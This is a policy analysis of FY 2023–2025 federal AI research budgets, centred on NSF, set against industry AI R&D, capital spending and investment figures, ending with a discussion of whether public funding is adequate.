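For FY 2025, NSF requested more core AI funding than any other agency with its own row in the NITRD supplement. Its total AI request was the second largest, well behind that of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The table lists the requests in millions of dollars, using figures from the National Science and Technology Council and adding each department's branches together.

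| Agency | Core AI | AI crosscut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 309.3 | 807.7 | 1,117.0 |
| NSF | 493.6 | 196.9 | 690.5 |
| Department of Defense, including DARPA | 547.0 | 129.1 | 676.1 |
| Department of Energy, including its nuclear security agency | 244.6 | 114.9 | 359.5 |
| Department of Agriculture | 102.0 | 35.5 | 137.5 |
| NIST | 84.8 | 10.0 | 94.8 |
| All others | 173.2 | 67.5 | 240.7 |
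| Total | 1,954.5 | 1,361.6 | 3,316.1 |

NSF ranks first in core AI funding only because the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) reports separately from the rest of the Department of Defense. Together, DARPA and the rest of the department requested 11% more core AI funding than NSF. Their total enacted AI funding in FY 2024 was also higher, at $714.5 million compared with NSF's $602.6 million.

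NIH's lead comes from its crosscut, more than half of which is data management. NIH counted 30.5% of its data management spending as AI in each year from FY 2023 to FY 2025, so it probably applies a fixed percentage, as NSF seems to. NIH's crosscut would have to shrink by more than half before NSF overtook it, so the ranking is fairly reliable even if the percentages are rough. NSF's later plan of $965 million for FY 2025 belongs to a different series, but it is also below NIH's request.

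Some of the money at other agencies is for testing AI systems. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency asked for an extra $30.0 million, largely for computing to "red-team" leading AI systems, or deliberately attack them to find dangerous behavior. The requested increase is about four times the yearly cost of NSF's identifiable trustworthy-AI programs.

### What the defense figure leaves out

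NITRD describes these totals as "nondefense" on its website, although they include $676.1 million from the Department of Defense. The supplement has covered all of the department's unclassified programs since its FY 2023 edition, according to Federal Budget IQ (2023). It therefore excludes classified research. It also has no row for the intelligence agencies, although their research arm takes part in the NITRD program. The supplement covers only research and development (R&D), so it omits what the military pays to buy and run finished AI systems. The true defense total is certainly higher, but the supplement can't be used to estimate by how much.

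### The $32 billion target

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the government to double nondefense AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The commission called this target "a modest down payment on future breakthroughs". The starting point was about $1 billion a year, according to Research Professional News' *Academics, industry and officials say $1bn annual public funding should be $32bn*.

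Spending quickly fell behind this path. Doubling every year from $1 billion in 2021 gives $4 billion in 2023, $8 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in 2025. The supplement shows spending outside the Department of Defense of $2.47 billion for FY 2023 (actual), $2.26 billion for FY 2024 (enacted) and $2.64 billion for FY 2025 (request). Spending was therefore 62% of the amount on the path in 2023, and would have been 17% in 2025 if Congress had granted the requests in full.

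*Innovation Lightbulb*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar comparison but says that the government "invested" $3.3 billion in nondefense AI research in FY 2025. That figure is the amount requested and includes defense, so correcting it makes the shortfall larger.

NSF could hardly have absorbed its share of $32 billion. The agency accounts for about 26% of the nondefense request, and 26% of the target would be $8.4 billion, nearly as much as Congress gave the whole agency for FY 2026. The commission planned to spend much of the money elsewhere. Its draft report proposed a separate National Technology Foundation to fund academic and small-business research and AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding*. The draft justified the target by comparing it with federal spending on biomedical research, which was already close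 to that level.

### Four ways to measure industry spending

Comparisons between NSF and industry often go wrong because people use four quite different measures of what companies spend.

US businesses spent $62.4 billion of their own money on AI research and development in 2023 and another $2.4 billion from others, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*. This spending includes salaries, materials and rented computing. The center, which is NSF's statistical office, runs the survey with the Census Bureau.

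Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that last more than a year, such as data centers and their chips. Most headline figures for cloud companies' AI spending are capital expenditure. A company doesn't count the purchase of a building or chip as R&D expense, but it does count the yearly depreciation if researchers use the asset. Adding capital expenditure to R&D expense therefore counts some money twice.

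CSIS reports that US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. This is what investors paid for stakes in companies, which may not spend the money for years or may not spend it on research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public in October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

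The cost of training one model usually means the computing for a single training run, sometimes with staff and earlier experiments added. It is part of a developer's R&D expense, and companies seldom publish it. Sacra, which analyzes private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. That is a loose upper limit on the cost of training any one model in that period, because it covers every model Anthropic trained as well as answering customers' requests.

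R&D expense is the closest of the four to an NSF grant, because both pay for research, and mostly for the people who do it. In the federal survey, salaries and benefits make up half of what companies spend on their own R&D in the United States, before counting stock awards. The match is still loose, because NSF may count a three-year grant in full in the first year, while a company records its costs as they arise.

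Company accounts are more current than the survey but harder to use. Anthropic lost $693 million from operations on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), so its operating costs were about $17.0 billion. That total combines research with sales, administration and the cost of serving customers.

### The ratio for 2023

The fairest comparison uses 2023, which has both a survey estimate for industry and an actual figure for NSF. Businesses spent an estimated $64.8 billion on AI R&D, about 84 times the NITRD total of $773.0 million for NSF. The industry figure is for the calendar year and the NSF figure is for the fiscal year, which overlap by nine months.

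Much of that gap reflects the kind of work businesses do. Development, which turns existing knowledge into new or better products, accounts for 79% of all US business R&D, while applied research accounts for 15% and basic research for 6%, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. If AI R&D has the same mix, businesses spent about $13.8 billion on AI research in 2023, including $3.9 billion on basic research. The mix for AI could easily be different, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates.

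The table shows how the ratio changes with the measure. The two capital figures cover every company that does R&D, in all fields, because the survey doesn't separate capital spending on AI.

| Industry measure | Industry amount ($ million) | NSF AI total in the NITRD supplement ($ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI basic research, 2023, if AI has the average mix | 3,900 | 773.0 (FY 2023 actual) | 5 |
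| AI basic and applied research, 2023, on the same assumption | 13,800 | 773.0 (FY 2023 actual) | 18 |
| Capital spending on assets for R&D, all fields, 2023 | 38,025 | 773.0 (FY 2023 actual) | 49 |
| All AI R&D, 2023 | 64,810 | 773.0 (FY 2023 actual) | 84 |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | over 109,000 | 602.6 (FY 2024 enacted) | over 180 |
| All capital spending by companies that do R&D, 2023 | 909,958 | 773.0 (FY 2023 actual) | 1,177 |

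The last row makes no sense as a measure of AI research because it includes car factories and oil refineries. Writers often make a milder version of the same mistake when they compare NSF's grants with the full price of a data center that trains models for a month and serves customers for the rest of the year. Such a data center is mostly not a research asset.

Even the figure of 84 is uncertain, because nonresponse is high enough that imputation and reweighting account for more than half of the survey's AI estimate. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) had put business AI R&D at $20.6 billion for 2020, and its table for 2022, *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, lists $37.0 billion. A further rise of 75% in 2023 is plausible given the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but some of it may be due to companies relabelling other R&D as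 AI, which they can do as easily as NSF. Some companies also removed spending that didn't meet the definition of R&D from their 2023 reports, which should have lowered the figure. NCSES says this change weakens comparisons with earlier years.

The gap has probably widened since. Anthropic alone spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, all within FY 2025. That is 4.5 times what NSF planned to spend on AI in the full fiscal year. Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled in the same months of 2026.

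### Whether public funding is too small

People who think public funding is too small usually make two arguments, one about the frontier and one about independence.

The frontier argument is that academics can't study the most capable AI systems if they can't afford to build them. Spending figures support the premise that they can't afford to. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, NSF's entire AI plan for FY 2025 would have lasted nine days. But more NSF funding would not close the gap. Anthropic was spending more than $39 billion a year on compute, so even the commission's $32 billion target, spent on nothing else, would not have matched one company. In 2021 that target could pass for a plan to keep public research near the frontier, but by late 2026 no plausible NSF budget could do so.

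The independence argument is stronger. Almost 4,000 companies did AI research in 2022, and about 40 of them, each with at least 25,000 US employees, did nearly half of industry's total. If a few companies build the leading models, pay the best salaries and decide who gets access, outside researchers may find it hard to check the companies' claims or study harms the companies would prefer not to publicize. NSF's own programs also rely on these companies, through donated computing for NAIRR and Nvidia's share of the open-models project. The public alternative therefore has to be large enough for researchers to turn down a company's offer, although none of this proves that company money has distorted university research.

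Defenders of the current model reply that dollars are a poor measure because NSF pays for trained people, published results, and research with no obvious customer, all of which companies undersupply. The last claim has decent support. In 2024, the federal government funded 40% of US basic research and business funded 34%, even though business funded 75% of all R&D, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). Few companies would pay for an institute that studies how forecasters communicate uncertainty about coastal storms.

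The evidence on NSF's role in training researchers is more mixed. Its $773.0 million would cover a year of about 3,900 average research grants, many of which support a doctoral student who may later work in industry. Yet federal agencies supported only 14% of the nearly 600,000 full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health in 2024. The federal share is probably higher among doctoral students, since many master's students pay for their own studies. NIH and NSF together supported 54% of the federally funded students, or roughly 45,000 across all fields. Immigration matters at least as much for the supply of AI researchers. Temporary visa holders earned 61% of US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, and about three quarters of visa holders with science and engineering doctorates were still in the country five years after graduating.

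So the 84 to 1 ratio is weak evidence of whether NSF spends enough. A university group might find a flaw in a widely used training method on one $600,000 grant, while a company might spend a thousand times as much on a product that adds nothing to public knowledge. But if an NSF dollar can buy something that an industry dollar doesn't, that is as much a reason to increase NSF's spending as to be content with the present amount.

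The quality of the AI proposals that NSF turns down would be a more useful test of its AI budget than a comparison with industry spending. If reviewers rate many of them as highly as the funded ones, the budget is too small by NSF's own standards.
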